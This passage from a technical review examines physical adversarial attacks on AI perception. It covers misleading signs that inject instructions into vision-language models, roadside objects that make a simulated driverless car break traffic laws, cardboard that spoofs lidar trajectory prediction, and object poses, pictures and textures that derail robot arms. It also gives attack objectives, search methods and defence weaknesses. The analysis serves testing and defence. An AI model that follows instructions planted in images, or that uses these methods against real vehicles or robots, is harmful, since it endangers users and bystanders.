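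Li and Chen also didn't test the same text as an image overlay on the same frames. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the success rate drops when the text is on a real object with perspective, shadows and a believable position. With a 55% success rate, the remaining attacks could have failed because the sign was hard to read, or because the words wouldn't have misled the model in any form.

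### Defences against a readable sign

The easiest defence to add is an instruction that tells the model to ignore any commands in the image. In Li and Chen's first version, this lowered PI3D's success rate from 61.7% to 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 63.9% to 50.5% on GPT-4o-mini.

A similar instruction worked far better in Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, where the notes then succeeded in only 7% of trials on GPT-4o and 0.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and texts differ, but the task probably matters too. A robot that has to put a banana in the blue basket can ignore writing altogether, whereas a model that has to describe everything in view must report a sign's words without treating them as true. Even in the robot test, GPT-4o still followed two of the 20 notes every time when the user's command included a sorting rule.

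Li and Chen also tried known-answer detection, in which the defender gives the model a small task with a known answer and treats a wrong answer as evidence of an attack. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to output a code word if the image contained instructions. They report that the defense missed every attack and wrongly flagged 13.9% of clean frames.

According to the first version of the paper, the program classed a frame as compromised when the code word was missing. A model that did exactly as asked would output the code word for every attack, so the program would class every attack as clean. The 100% miss rate may therefore reflect the scoring rule, although Li and Chen attribute it to the strength of the signs.

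A more selective approach is to hide suspicious text before the image reaches the model. TaCo-Guard, which Li and colleagues developed for smart glasses, uses a separate program to find the text and a small language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction. It then blurs any text rated above 0.7. Without TaCo-Guard, the attacks on Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model in the study, succeeded every time on three tasks: describing a scene, finding an exit and judging whether the path ahead was safe. TaCo-Guard lowered those success rates to between 12% and 15%.

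Unlike a filter that covers all writing, TaCo-Guard can leave useful signs visible. But it depends on its text detector reading at least as well as the protected model. It would miss a tilted or distant sign that only the protected model can read. The rating step may also miss text that only hints at a false scene, because such text contains no instruction.

A device with a depth sensor could also check whether a sign is supported, lies flat against a surface and is a normal size. This would catch the sign that hovered in the living room, but not a board hanging neatly on a wall, which is what a successful search with a plausibility penalty tends to produce. The attacker and the defender would be using nearly the same criteria, so improving the check would also show the attacker what to optimise.

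Combining several views helps a defender only if the sign is missing or unreadable in most of them. Suppose a sign misleads the model in 74% of the frames where it appears, and the defender takes the majority answer from three such frames. If the errors were independent, the attack would succeed more often, in 83% of cases. Consecutive frames usually produce similar errors, so the real figure would probably be closer to 74%.

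Looking in other directions is more promising. A device that turned through the eight directions of the robot route would see the sign in at most three, so a majority vote over its descriptions would favor an office over a library by at least five to three. This takes more time and more model calls, and it suits questions about the whole room better than questions about one object. It can also make the device ignore a sign it should obey, such as a wet paint warning visible from only one side.

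A safer rule might be to look again or ask the user when views disagree, instead of accepting the majority answer. This could also expose some attacks that contain no text, which TaCo-Guard can't detect because there is nothing for it to read.

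## Ordinary roadside objects placed within the rules: TrashFuzz

A rubbish bin is an ordinary sight at the side of a road and has no writing on it for a filter to detect. In *Are Existing Road Design Guidelines Suitable for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Sun, Poskitt and Sun (2024) searched for arrangements of bins, benches, trees and fire hydrants that make a driverless car break traffic laws. Their program, TrashFuzz, is named after fuzzing, which tests software by trying many varied inputs until some cause a failure. The conference version is *Natural adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

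The car runs version 7.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo combines cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. A simulator called LGSVL simulates the street, sends camera images and laser readings to Apollo, and moves the car as Apollo directs. The search has black-box access to Apollo and tracks the car's movements.

The camera's path isn't fixed in advance, because a bin that makes the car slow down also changes what the car sees next. TrashFuzz counts a drive as a success if the car breaks a traffic law at any point.

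### Street rules as a hard constraint

Sun and colleagues wrote 12 placement rules, based on Singapore's code for street works, its tree-planting guidelines and advice from three waste companies. Most of the rules set distances. Let d(o, r) be the distance in metres from an object o to a road r, and n(r) the road's number of lanes. Two rules for fixed objects are:

n(r) ≥ 2 ⇒ d(o, r) > 0.6

n(r) < 2 ⇒ d(o, r) > 10

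The first rule requires the object to be more than 0.6 m from a road with two or more lanes, and the second requires it to be more than 10 m from a one-lane road. A bench 2 m from the kerb is therefore allowed on a two-lane street but not on a one-lane street. The wording of the second rule only forbids fixed boxes "near" a minor road, so the figure of 10 m is probably the researchers' own interpretation.

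The rule for a bin b beside a road r and a footpath p also uses their widths w:

d(b, r) > 0 and ( d(b, p) > 0 or w(p) − w(b) > 1.5 )

The bin must stay off the road, and a bin on the footpath must leave more than 1.5 m of the footpath's width free. A bin 0.6 m wide may therefore stand on a footpath 2.5 m wide but not on one 2 m wide.

In the general objective, these rules define the allowed set A, and there is no penalty P. TrashFuzz rejects any placement that breaks a rule, whereas PI3D gives an odd placement a lower score but can still accept it. *Constraint-Guided Automatic Side Object Placement for Steering Control Testing in Virtual Environment* earlier used a solver to generate roadside scenes that satisfy such constraints. TrashFuzz adds a search for valid scenes that cause failures.

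To measure how restrictive the rules are, Sun and colleagues scattered objects at random over an area of 150 by 60 m in front of the car. All the rules held for 56% of scenes with one object, 10% of scenes with four and 1.6% of scenes with seven. If each of seven objects independently had a 56% chance of passing, all seven would pass 1.7% of the time, so the rules limit where each object may stand but have almost no effect on where objects may stand relative to one another.

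### Scoring a near miss

A test that reports only whether the car broke a law gives a search as little guidance as a classifier that returns only labels. TrashFuzz therefore uses signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. A speed limit of 100 km/h becomes:

φ = □( speed < 100 )

The square means "at every moment". Besides true or false, the formula has a robustness value, which measures how far the drive is from breaking it:

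ρ = min over t of ( 100 − speed(t) )

If the car's speed is 0, 60 and then 90 km/h, the differences are 100, 40 and 10, so ρ = 10. A drive that peaks at 97 km/h has ρ = 3. Both drives are legal, but the search can use ρ to rank the second as closer to a violation. A peak of 104 km/h gives ρ = −4, and TrashFuzz counts any value of 0 or less as a violation.

For two conditions joined by "and", the robustness is the smaller of their two values, which can hide one way of breaking a law. Suppose a rule requires a speed above 10 and below 100 km/h. At 20 km/h the margins are 10 and 80, so the robustness is 10 and does not show how far the speed is from the upper limit. Sun and colleagues avoid this by splitting each law into violation goals, each of which is one way to break it. Their 24 Chinese traffic laws give 82 goals.

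The encoding of each object has four numbers: its distance ahead of the car's starting point, its distance to the side, its rotation and a code for its type. The first three describe the pose of an upright object on the ground. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with a random valid scene of one to seven objects and simulate the drive.
2. For each object in turn, make a random change that obeys the rules, and simulate the drive again.
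3. Calculate the robustness of every drive for every goal not yet reached. If a value is 0 or less, save the scene and cross off the goal.
4. For the other goals, divide the change in robustness by the change in the object's numbers.
5. Build the next scene from the change with the largest ratio, ignoring its sign, and go back to step 1 with that scene.

The search stops when it has reached every goal or used all 620 drives. With seven objects, each round takes eight drives, so the search can run for about 77 rounds.

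The search is greedy because it always follows the change with the largest apparent effect. The ratio is only a rough guide. An object's type code is just its position in a list, so replacing an object with the next one in the list counts as a change of 1, the same as moving it by a metre. The published algorithm also compares goals directly even when their units differ, such as metres and kilometres per hour, which may favour goals with large numbers.

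### Fifteen laws, some of them broken anyway

TrashFuzz found scenes in which Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws. LawBreaker, an earlier tool that changes the behaviour of other vehicles and pedestrians, found violations of 14 of the same laws. The extra law TrashFuzz found Apollo breaking concerns who gives way when vehicles turn at a junction.

Sun and colleagues also ran LawBreaker's genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates successful scenes, on the same roadside objects with the same rules and number of drives, so that only the search method differed. The table gives the average number of violation goals reached in four rounds.

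| Objects | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 7 | 11.25 | 11.5 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 16.25 | 18.25 |
| TrashFuzz | 7 | 13.25 | 13 | 15.75 | 15.5 | 18 | 18.5 | 19.75 |

The greedy search averaged about two more goals than the genetic algorithm, but the results of individual rounds overlapped. With seven objects, the greedy search's results ranged from 17 to 22 and the genetic algorithm's from 15 to 23.

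With no objects added to the street, Apollo already reached seven of the goals, so the objects can account for only about 13 of the 20 it reached with seven objects. The published results don't show which of the 15 laws Apollo also broke without added objects. Several of those laws concern turn signals and warning lights, and it is hard to see how a bin would stop a car from signalling unless it caused an unplanned manoeuvre.

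TrashFuzz also does not compare its search with random placements that follow the rules. That comparison would show how much the search contributes, since 620 varied drives might reach many goals by chance.

In most of the failures, Apollo hesitated and failed to proceed. In only a few did it drive more aggressively, though Sun and colleagues do not report how many failures were of each kind. Some of the hesitation followed classification errors that lasted for much of the drive, such as mistaking a bin for a pedestrian or two neighbouring bins for one vehicle.

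In the most dangerous case, a few objects along the route made Apollo's traffic-light module keep reporting green whatever the real colour was, and the car drove through a red light. In other scenes, the module kept reporting red or yellow, and the car waited indefinitely.

### Perception, planning or the simulator?

Sun and colleagues blame Apollo's perception, because the simulator's images and laser readings looked normal. Separate tests partly support this explanation. At some positions and angles, Apollo took ordinary bins for vehicles, bicycles or pedestrians. Autoware, another open-source driving system, took a mailbox and a pine tree for pedestrians in a different simulator. But Sun and colleagues don't report error rates for these tests or link particular errors to broken traffic laws.

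The red-light case looks least like an ordinary recognition error, because a bin on the verge doesn't change the colour of a traffic light in the image. Sun and colleagues describe the module as overloaded, which suggests that it may fall behind and leave the car acting on an old reading. Whether that happens depends on the computer as well as the street. The researchers ran Apollo and the simulator on separate machines, kept the average delay below 0.1 seconds, and repeated each failure at least three times. They acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of the test environment, and occasional long delays are possible even when the average is low.

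Repeating a test only partly guards against chance failures. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that an earlier study of the simulator CARLA found a third of driving scenarios potentially flaky, meaning that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. A failure that occurs in half of all runs has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three of three repeats, and TrashFuzz checks hundreds of drives against dozens of goals, which gives such failures many chances to appear.

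A car can also hesitate when its perception is correct. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for roadside objects that make a car stop because of its planning rules. They found that the planner in Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 adds a 0.4 m margin to each obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining gap is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 m wide by default. If one box sits just outside each edge of a 2.8 m lane, the gap is 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.0 m, so the car stops even though the lane is empty.

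If version 7.0 has the same margin, it can't explain failures caused by TrashFuzz's benches and hydrants, which stand more than 0.6 m from the road. It could still explain failures caused by bins, which may stand right at the edge. A direct test would be to repeat the drive with Apollo's planner given the true list of objects and the true colour of each light. Any violation that remained would have a cause other than perception.

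### Cardboard beside a parked car

Perception is more clearly at fault in an attack from *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024). Lou, Zhu and colleagues placed cardboard around a parked car so that a passing driverless car would predict that the parked car was about to pull out. The driverless car uses lidar instead of a camera, but the attacker still has to choose where to put ordinary objects.

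The victim's software works in stages. A detector draws a three-dimensional box around the parked car, a tracker links the boxes over time, a predictor forecasts the car's path from its last five states, and a planner reacts. Laser reflections from the cardboard shift the box or turn it to face another way. With white-box access to the models, the attacker solves:

maximise over L:  E_v [ Interference( Y_v, P_v ) ]

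L is the set of cardboard locations and v is the victim's speed. Y_v is the path the victim predicts for the parked car, and P_v is the victim's own planned path. The interference grows as the two paths get closer.

Speed matters because it changes where the car scans the scene from in the moments before it arrives. Lou and colleagues found that the predictor depends mostly on the latest state. Disturbing that state alone reduced the average distance between the two paths from 6.3 to 2.7 m. They therefore chose one attack point on the road, where the scanner's view is the same at any speed. Only the four earlier states vary with speed, and the search averages over them using EOT.

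The search first tries a sample of cardboard locations and records how each one changes the detected box. It then looks for a change to the box that would bring the paths together over the whole range of speeds. Finally, it picks the sampled locations whose effects are closest to this change and tests small moves around them. This takes much less computation than testing every location at every speed. On 100 recorded driving scenes, the method did better with 400 queries than a brute-force search did with 2,000.

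The "collision rate" is the share of cases in which the predicted path crossed the victim's planned path; no cars actually collided. The highest rate was 63%, with 2,000 queries. With 100 queries, the victim's plan changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change in just over half of cases.

For the physical test, Lou and colleagues put two A3-sized pieces of cardboard on tripods beside a parked Tesla. They planned the locations from a drive at 5 km/h and tested them at 5 and 10 km/h, with the Tesla on either side of the road. They counted an attack as successful if the planned path changed by more than 1 m on average, and 18 of 20 trials succeeded. Random locations failed in all ten trials. On the left side, brute force succeeded in six of ten trials and the full method in nine of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

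These trials support the claim about speed only at a walking or jogging pace. They were also less complete than TrashFuzz's simulated drives, because the driving software's decisions did not affect the laser readings it received next. The test car recorded the readings as it passed, and the researchers ran the software on the recordings afterwards.

Small errors in position had a large effect. Moving each piece of cardboard by 0.1 m reduced the successes to three in five, and moving it by 0.3 m reduced them to one in five. Turning the pieces by up to 30 degrees made no difference. The detector divides space into cells about 0.1 m wide, so a small shift can move reflections into another cell, while turning a piece mostly leaves them where they were.

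The attack also sometimes makes the detected box reverse direction between two frames. A real car can't do this, so a defender can check for it. Replacing such impossible states with physically reasonable ones lowered the collision rate from 40% to 25%.

Lou and colleagues did not restrict placement with street rules like TrashFuzz's. In their tests on recorded scenes, objects could be placed above the parked car without support. In their physical test, they searched strips around the car that were 0.4 m deep. TrashFuzz requires half a metre between a bin and any vehicle. If the same rule applied to cardboard, it would probably exclude every location in those strips.

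### Permitted placements and normal ones

A placement can follow all 12 rules and still look strange. The rules keep roads, footpaths, pipes and lamp posts clear, but none of them covers appearance. They would allow a bench facing a blank wall, or seven bins on a street without houses. One failure that Sun and colleagues describe involves a bin lying on its side next to a bench, and no rule requires bins to stand upright. The researchers call their scenes natural because they satisfy the guidelines, but they didn't ask people to rate how natural the scenes look.

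Many normal streets break the placement rules. On collection day, bins often touch each other or block the footpath. A driverless car has to cope with those streets, but TrashFuzz doesn't test them.

An attacker can move a bin in a minute but can't easily plant a tree or install a hydrant, so TrashFuzz is more convincing as a safety test than as an attack. Streets like the ones it finds could arise without any attacker, and a developer would find it harder to dismiss a failure on a street that the guidelines permit than one caused by a floating sign. Anyone can also check a distance against a written rule, which is an advantage over using a language model to score plausibility.

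Sun and colleagues suggest that road guidelines may need to take driverless cars into account. That seems premature, because they tested only one version of one driving system in one simulator, with placement rules from Singapore and traffic laws from China. Correcting the software would also be easier than moving street furniture.

A developer first needs the failure rate on random streets that follow the rules, because TrashFuzz searches for failures and its results don't show how common they are. The developer should then repeat each failure in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritizes results on which two simulators agree, because these are less likely to be flaky.

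Detailed simulators are slow. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reduces testing time by predicting when a simpler simulator will give the same result. With the same time budget, the method found about twice as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. It would save less time for TrashFuzz, because simple simulators usually skip the sensors and give the driving system the location of every object. They can't reproduce perception failures, but they can help to distinguish them from planning failures. If the car stops beside the same bin in both simulators, the planner is probably the cause.

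## Objects on a robot's table: Eva-VLA

One misread camera image may not harm a robot arm's task, just as a driverless car can mistake a bin for a pedestrian in one frame and still finish its drive legally. A vision-language-action model receives a new image many times during a task and outputs a small movement each time. If the arm reaches too far to the left, the next image shows the gap and the model can correct it. *CycleVLA* (2026) describes tests in which a person disturbed a robot's work by hand, waiting until each subtask was nearly finished because the robot dealt with disturbances earlier in the subtask by reaching for the moved object again.

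Small errors do more damage when they all point the same way. Suppose an arm is 1 mm off at each of 100 steps and never corrects itself. Random errors to the left and right typically add up to about 1 cm, but errors in one direction add up to 10 cm, which is enough to miss a cup. *BadWAM* (2026), which applies pixel perturbations to a related type of robot model, reports that errors in the robot's actions built up in this way over the run, and that their total was much larger when the task failed. An object in an unusual pose could have a similar effect, because it appears in image after image.

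An attack on a robot has to be judged by whether the robot finishes its task. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks such as picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate. It uses four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, with 50 trials per task. A trial also fails if it exceeds a step limit taken from the training data, so a robot that recovers from a mistake too slowly still fails.

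### Three angles or two coordinates

Eva-VLA runs a separate search for each type of change to the scene. One rotates an important object and has three unknowns (yaw, pitch and roll). Another slides an everyday picture, such as a barcode or QR code, across the tabletop and has two unknowns. A third changes the lighting, so it isn't a placement attack.

The program draws the picture into the table's surface, so the picture always lies flat, has the right perspective and can't cover an object standing on the table. The search doesn't change the picture or its angle. The sticker attack on faces has the same design, but other attacks on robots optimise a patch or an object's whole surface.

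All three searches need only black-box access, and they share one objective:

maximise over p:  E_{Θ∼p} [ −Σ_i cos( a_i, a_i′ ) + λ · F ]

Θ stands for the three angles or the two coordinates, and p is the distribution to be found. At step i, a_i is the robot's action in the ordinary scene and a_i′ is its action in the changed one. Each action has three numbers for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The cosine is 1 if two actions point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. F is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise.

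Neither term would work well alone. F doesn't measure how close a successful run came to failing. The cosines also reward harmless detours, because a robot can complete the same task in many ways. Liu and colleagues therefore make λ large. Over N steps the sum of cosines can vary by at most 2N, so in a run of 200 steps any λ above 400 ranks every failure above every success. Unlike PI3D's objective, this one has no plausibility penalty, and only the ranges of the unknowns limit the search.

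The cosine is only a rough measure of deviation. It ignores the size of a movement, and it counts the same movements made two steps late as different. It can also change little when a movement reverses direction. If the gripper command is 1 and the only movement is 0.1 to the left, switching to 0.1 to the right still gives a cosine of 0.98.

### How CMA-ES searches

Eva-VLA searches with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which Hansen (2016) explains in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*. The method keeps a cloud of promising candidates, described by a bell-shaped distribution, and moves and reshapes it in rounds:

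1. **Sample.** Draw candidates x_k = m + σ · N(0, C). The mean m is the centre of the cloud and σ is its overall size. The covariance matrix C gives its shape: how widely each unknown varies, and which ones vary together.
2. **Evaluate.** Run the task with each candidate and rank the candidates by the objective.
3. **Move the mean.** The new mean is a weighted average of the best candidates, m′ = Σ w_i x_i, with the largest weight on the best.
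4. **Reshape the cloud.** With y_i = (x_i − m)/σ, set C′ = (1 − c) · C + c · Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ. The learning rate c determines how quickly new results replace old ones.
5. **Resize the cloud.** Increase σ if the mean has been moving in a consistent direction over recent rounds, and reduce it if the moves have been cancelling out.

Suppose the best three candidates have roll angles of 40, 60 and 20 degrees, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The new mean roll is then 20 + 18 + 4 = 42 degrees.

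Step 4 measures distances from the old mean, so if the best candidates all lie to one side of it, the cloud stretches in that direction and the next round searches further that way. Measuring from the new mean would capture only the spread among the best candidates, and the cloud would tend to shrink before reaching a good region. The full method also adds a term to C for the mean's recent path, which helps when each round has few candidates.

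CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, not their scores. If each candidate is scored on a single run, raising λ from 500 to 5,000 in the example above would not affect the search. Ranking also works well when the objective jumps at a task failure, whereas following a gradient would not.

Liu and colleagues test ten candidates per round for up to 50 rounds, or 500 candidates per search, and stop early if the results level off. The robot must attempt the task in simulation for each candidate, so the search is slower than one that only runs a classifier on a single image.

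### Harm from any rotation and harm from the search

The four models are OpenVLA; its faster successor, OpenVLA-OFT; UniVLA, which learns partly from internet videos; and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

| Model | Clean scene | Random rotation | Searched rotation | Random picture position | Searched picture position |
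|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 33.0 | 71.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 | 21.0 | 56.0 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 | 88.0 | 14.3 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35.0 | 86.0 | 12.0 | 46.0 |

For OpenVLA, random rotations add 32.5 points to the failure rate and the search adds another 27, so random rotation accounts for more than half of the increase. The same is true of OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, but for π0.5 random rotation adds only 31 points and the search adds another 51. π0.5 is the most reliable model in ordinary scenes, yet it has some of the highest failure rates under the search.

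With the picture on the table, most of the increase in failures comes from the search. A random position raises the failure rate by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the search adds another 34 to 50. The difference is clearest for UniVLA, whose failure rate on the Goal and Long tasks didn't rise with a picture in a random position. Pictures in searched positions raised it from 5% to 60% on Goal and from 10% to 73% on Long.

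Lighting did less damage than rotation for every model. Searched lighting raised π0.5's failure rate to only 12%, although OpenVLA's reached 63%.

These comparisons are between the average random pose and the worst pose found after trying up to 500 candidates. A fairer baseline would let random search try as many candidates. On the Spatial tasks, 18% of π0.5's runs with random rotations failed, so ten random rotations would include at least one failure about 86% of the time. It is harder to find rotations that make the robot fail repeatedly.

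CMA-ES seems to find such rotations. On those tasks, π0.5's failure rate rose from 18% at the start of the search to 93% after 40 rounds and 98% at the end. When Liu and colleagues then made the final distribution ten times wider, the rate fell back to 18%. Widening the distribution for the picture's position had a similar effect, lowering the failure rate from 75% to 17%. The bad poses therefore occupy a limited region. We can't tell the region's size in degrees or centimetres from a multiple of the final width, and that size matters to anyone who has to set the object down by hand.

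π0.5 does far better on a broader test of random changes. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a test that varies seven things, including the camera, the lighting and the layout of the objects. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists a success rate of 84.6% for π0.5 on it, compared with about 14% under Eva-VLA's searched rotations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since LIBERO-Plus averages over many changes that have nothing to do with pose.

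According to Fei and colleagues, rotation likely does so much harm because the models seem to have partly memorised where to move instead of locating the object they are asked for. When the researchers randomly changed the target object's position and orientation, several models did much worse, though some of them coped well with extra objects on the table. When the instruction was changed to name another object in the scene, the models usually still moved towards the original one.

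The robot movements recorded in Eva-VLA fit this explanation. When the object was rotated, the robot began much as it did in the clean scene but put the object down in the wrong place. When there was a picture on the table, the robot swung back and forth, drifted to one side and sometimes lost contact with the object.

Liu and colleagues repeated the three changes with a real robot arm and tasks of the form "put A into B". They show failures for each change, with the same jerky movements as in simulation. But the main paper gives no failure rates for the real arm, so it's hard to judge how much of the simulated effect carries over to it.

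### A knocked-over cup and an impossible one

Liu and colleagues let the object take any orientation and justify this with the example of a knocked-over cup. The example is fair, because cups do fall over and a useful robot should cope. But the full range also allows many other poses, and a cup would not stay in most of them.

A cylindrical cup 10 cm tall and 8 cm wide has its centre 5 cm above the table when it stands upright. If a program lays the cup on its side without changing that height, the cup hovers 1 cm above the table. If the program tilts it by 45 degrees, the lowest point of the cup is 5 × cos 45° + 4 × sin 45° ≈ 6.4 cm below the centre, which puts the edge 1.4 cm inside the table. Rotating the cup therefore also requires correcting its height, which the three rotation angles don't specify.

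Even at the right height, the cup would not stay tilted. If its weight is evenly distributed, it falls back upright from any tilt below about 39 degrees and onto its side from any larger tilt up to 90 degrees. A simulator with realistic gravity would therefore reduce a wide range of searched angles to a few resting poses. The robot would then see a different pose from the one the search recorded, and perhaps a different position, since a cup on its side can roll.

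Other stable poses may make the task impossible. A robot that picks up a bowl by its rim can't do so when the bowl is upside down, and it can't put anything into the bowl either. Eva-VLA's results count these failures in full, although a model with perfect vision would fail too. The search may even favour such scenes, because an impossible task earns the failure reward every time.

Researchers can check for both problems. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) moves objects to new places in LIBERO and lets each one settle. It discards the scene if the object touches anything besides the table or floor, or ends up more than 3 cm from its intended place. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) first gives each scene to a simple motion planner and keeps only the scenes where the planner completes the task. The planner sometimes knocks things over, but its success proves the task is possible. Eva-VLA's main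 text describes neither check.

The retraining experiment gives indirect evidence that many of the scenes were solvable. After Liu and colleagues retrained π0.5 on scenes the search had found, its failure rate under searched rotations fell from 85.8% to 56.8%, while its failure rate in clean scenes rose only from 4% to 5%. If both versions faced the same scenes, at least 29 percentage points of the original failure rate came from tasks the robot could learn to do. The remaining failures could come from hard scenes, impossible ones or both. Running a planner on those scenes would help to tell them apart.

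Training helped more against the picture, cutting the failure rate from 45.5% to 24.3%. Rotation causes higher failure rates, but the picture is better evidence that placement can exploit a weakness in the model. The picture can't fall over, block the gripper or change what the robot has to do, so when moving it makes the robot fail, the model's reaction to it is the likely cause.

### Mapping positional blind spots

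In a similar test, *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (An, He and colleagues, 2026) put one solid object that the robot should ignore on the table and changed only its position. The instruction, the target, the robot's starting pose and the camera stayed the same. The paper calls a region a positional blind spot if placing the distractor there makes failure much more likely than placing it elsewhere.

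With only two unknowns, a program can test the whole table instead of searching it. An and colleagues divide the permitted area into a 7-by-7 grid and run the task 20 times per cell, with the distractor at a different random point each time, for a total of 980 runs. The same grid would take 6,860 runs for an object's three angles and more than two million for all six pose numbers, so searches over more unknowns need a method such as CMA-ES.

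A high failure rate in a cell doesn't by itself reveal a blind spot, because the robot may fail just as often everywhere. The program therefore gives each cell a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = log [ P(data | p_in, p_out) / P(data | p_all) ]  if p_in > p_out, and 0 otherwise

Here p_in is the failure rate inside the cell, p_out is the rate across all other cells, and p_all is the rate over the whole table. The ratio measures how much better two separate rates fit the results than one shared rate. Suppose 12 of the 20 runs in a cell fail. If only a tenth of the other 960 runs fail, the LLR is about 14.5, which is good evidence of a local weakness. If half of them fail, the LLR is only about 0.4, which is not.

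The program ranks the cells by score and reports the top seven as blind spots, however low their scores are. It would therefore report seven even if the robot had no blind spots.

An and colleagues tested π0, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and VLA-Adapter on LIBERO, and all of them except VLA-Adapter on a second benchmark, VLA-Arena. With the distractor present, between 15% and 58% of runs failed, depending on the model and benchmark. The failures clustered in neighbouring cells, which differed between models, so an attacker couldn't assume that a position that made one model fail would do the same to another.

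The study doesn't report how often the robots failed at the same tasks without the distractor, so we can't tell how many failures the distractor caused overall. The clusters are stronger evidence, because only the distractor's position changed between cells. They also help explain why Fei and colleagues found that several models largely ignored extra objects, since an average over random positions can hide a small region where the distractor causes failures. The number of distractors also matters. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), existing models' success rates fell from at least 80% with no distractors to less than 10% as the table filled up.

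An and colleagues checked the method by comparing its seven cells with a reference map made using a finer 14-by-14 grid and about ten times as many runs. They measured the match with the F1-score, which combines the share of the reported area that is correct with the share of the true area that the method finds. The table gives averages over five models.

| Way of choosing positions | Correct share of reported area | Share of true area found | F1-score |
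|---|---|---|---|
| Random over the whole table | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Five runs per cell, then the ten worst cells | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Twenty runs in every cell | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The second method probably did worse than even coverage because five runs are too few to pick the worst cells reliably. The large gap between the first and third methods is harder to explain, since the 980 random positions also averaged about 20 runs per cell. Some of the gap may be due to chance or to differences in how the program ranked the cells.

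Reporting a fixed number of cells hurt the results most on UniVLA. The method found all of UniVLA's blind spot, but 71% of the area it reported was outside the blind spot.

For π0.5, the F1-score was 0.84 with a 7 by 7 grid but only 0.58 with an 8 by 8 grid, despite the extra runs. Some of this difference may come from how the grids line up with the reference map used to test them. Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers exactly four cells of the map, while the cells of the 8 by 8 grid cut across the map's cell boundaries.

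### Teaching the robot in its blind spots

To reduce the blind spots, a person puts the distractor in the reported cells and steers the robot through the task by remote control. The model is then trained on the successful runs with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

One round of training lowered π0.5's failure rate on LIBERO from 31% to 16%. A second lowered it to 8%, but it rose to 10% after a third, so most of the benefit came early. Across all the models and both benchmarks, the failure rate fell by 40% to 85% of its original value.

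The LLR fell much further, by at least 92%, but a lower LLR does not always mean fewer failures. It measures the contrast between the blind spot and the rest of the table, so a robot that failed everywhere would also have a low LLR. For example, a version of π0.5 trained for VLA-Arena had a far lower LLR than the version trained for LIBERO (56 compared with 950) but failed slightly more often (in 36% of runs compared with 31%).

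The gains carried over only weakly to other benchmarks. With the extra training, the π0.5 model succeeded in 14% of VLA-Arena tasks, up from 4%, but still in none of the VLABench tasks.

An and colleagues also didn't train a model on the same number of demonstrations with the distractor in random positions. Such a model might improve nearly as much, because any extra demonstrations with a distractor on the table could teach the robot to ignore it. If so, a developer could skip the 980 test runs and spend the time collecting more demonstrations.

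## An object that must work from every side: robots with moving cameras

A pose that misleads a robot from one camera position may fail from another, and a camera on a robot's wrist moves at every step. An attacker can cover an object with a pattern that works in most poses instead of searching for a good pose. Lee and colleagues did this in *Beyond the Patch* with a mustard bottle that draws a robot away from the tomato soup can it should reach.

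The robot's policy, the network that turns each camera image into a movement, processes images with a small classifier called ResNet18. Lee and colleagues had white-box access to it. They optimised only the bottle's texture (the colours on its surface), not its shape. The bottle's pose varied during the optimisation, as in EOT, but the program never searched for an effective one.

### A decoy that stays in view

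Robot simulators usually can't calculate how a change of colour on an object affects the final image. The program therefore renders the scene in the simulator and the bottle in a second renderer that can, and combines them:

I = (1 − M) ⊙ I_sim + M ⊙ I_diff

The mask M marks the bottle's pixels, as in the sticker formula. All views share one texture, so the program can't adjust a coloured area separately for each image. The area moves, shrinks and turns out of sight as it would on a real bottle.

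For each view, the program calculates a loss and tries to make its average as small as possible:

L = 1 − cos(h, d) + 0.1 · ‖p_next − p_decoy‖ + 0.01 · S

Here h is the direction the gripper would point after its next movement, and d is the direction from its new position to the bottle. The next term is the distance that would remain between the gripper and the bottle. S falls when the pixels that most influence the policy's movement are on the bottle rather than the can.

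Luring the robot towards the bottle also keeps the bottle in front of the camera. Lee and colleagues compared the luring loss with one that only maximised the error in the robot's movements. The robot missed the can in 82% of runs with the luring loss, but in only 15% with the other. They attribute the lower rate to the robot turning away, losing sight of the bottle and recovering. But the average error in its movements was only about a tenth as large as with the luring loss, so the optimisation may simply have gone badly.

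### Sampling the views a robot will have

The robot's camera would never reach many of the positions around a bottle. To get realistic views, the program starts the robot in a scene where the unattacked policy succeeds, lets it run for ten steps with the current texture on the bottle, and records the camera's views. As the texture improves, the robot moves differently, so the sample of views also changes.

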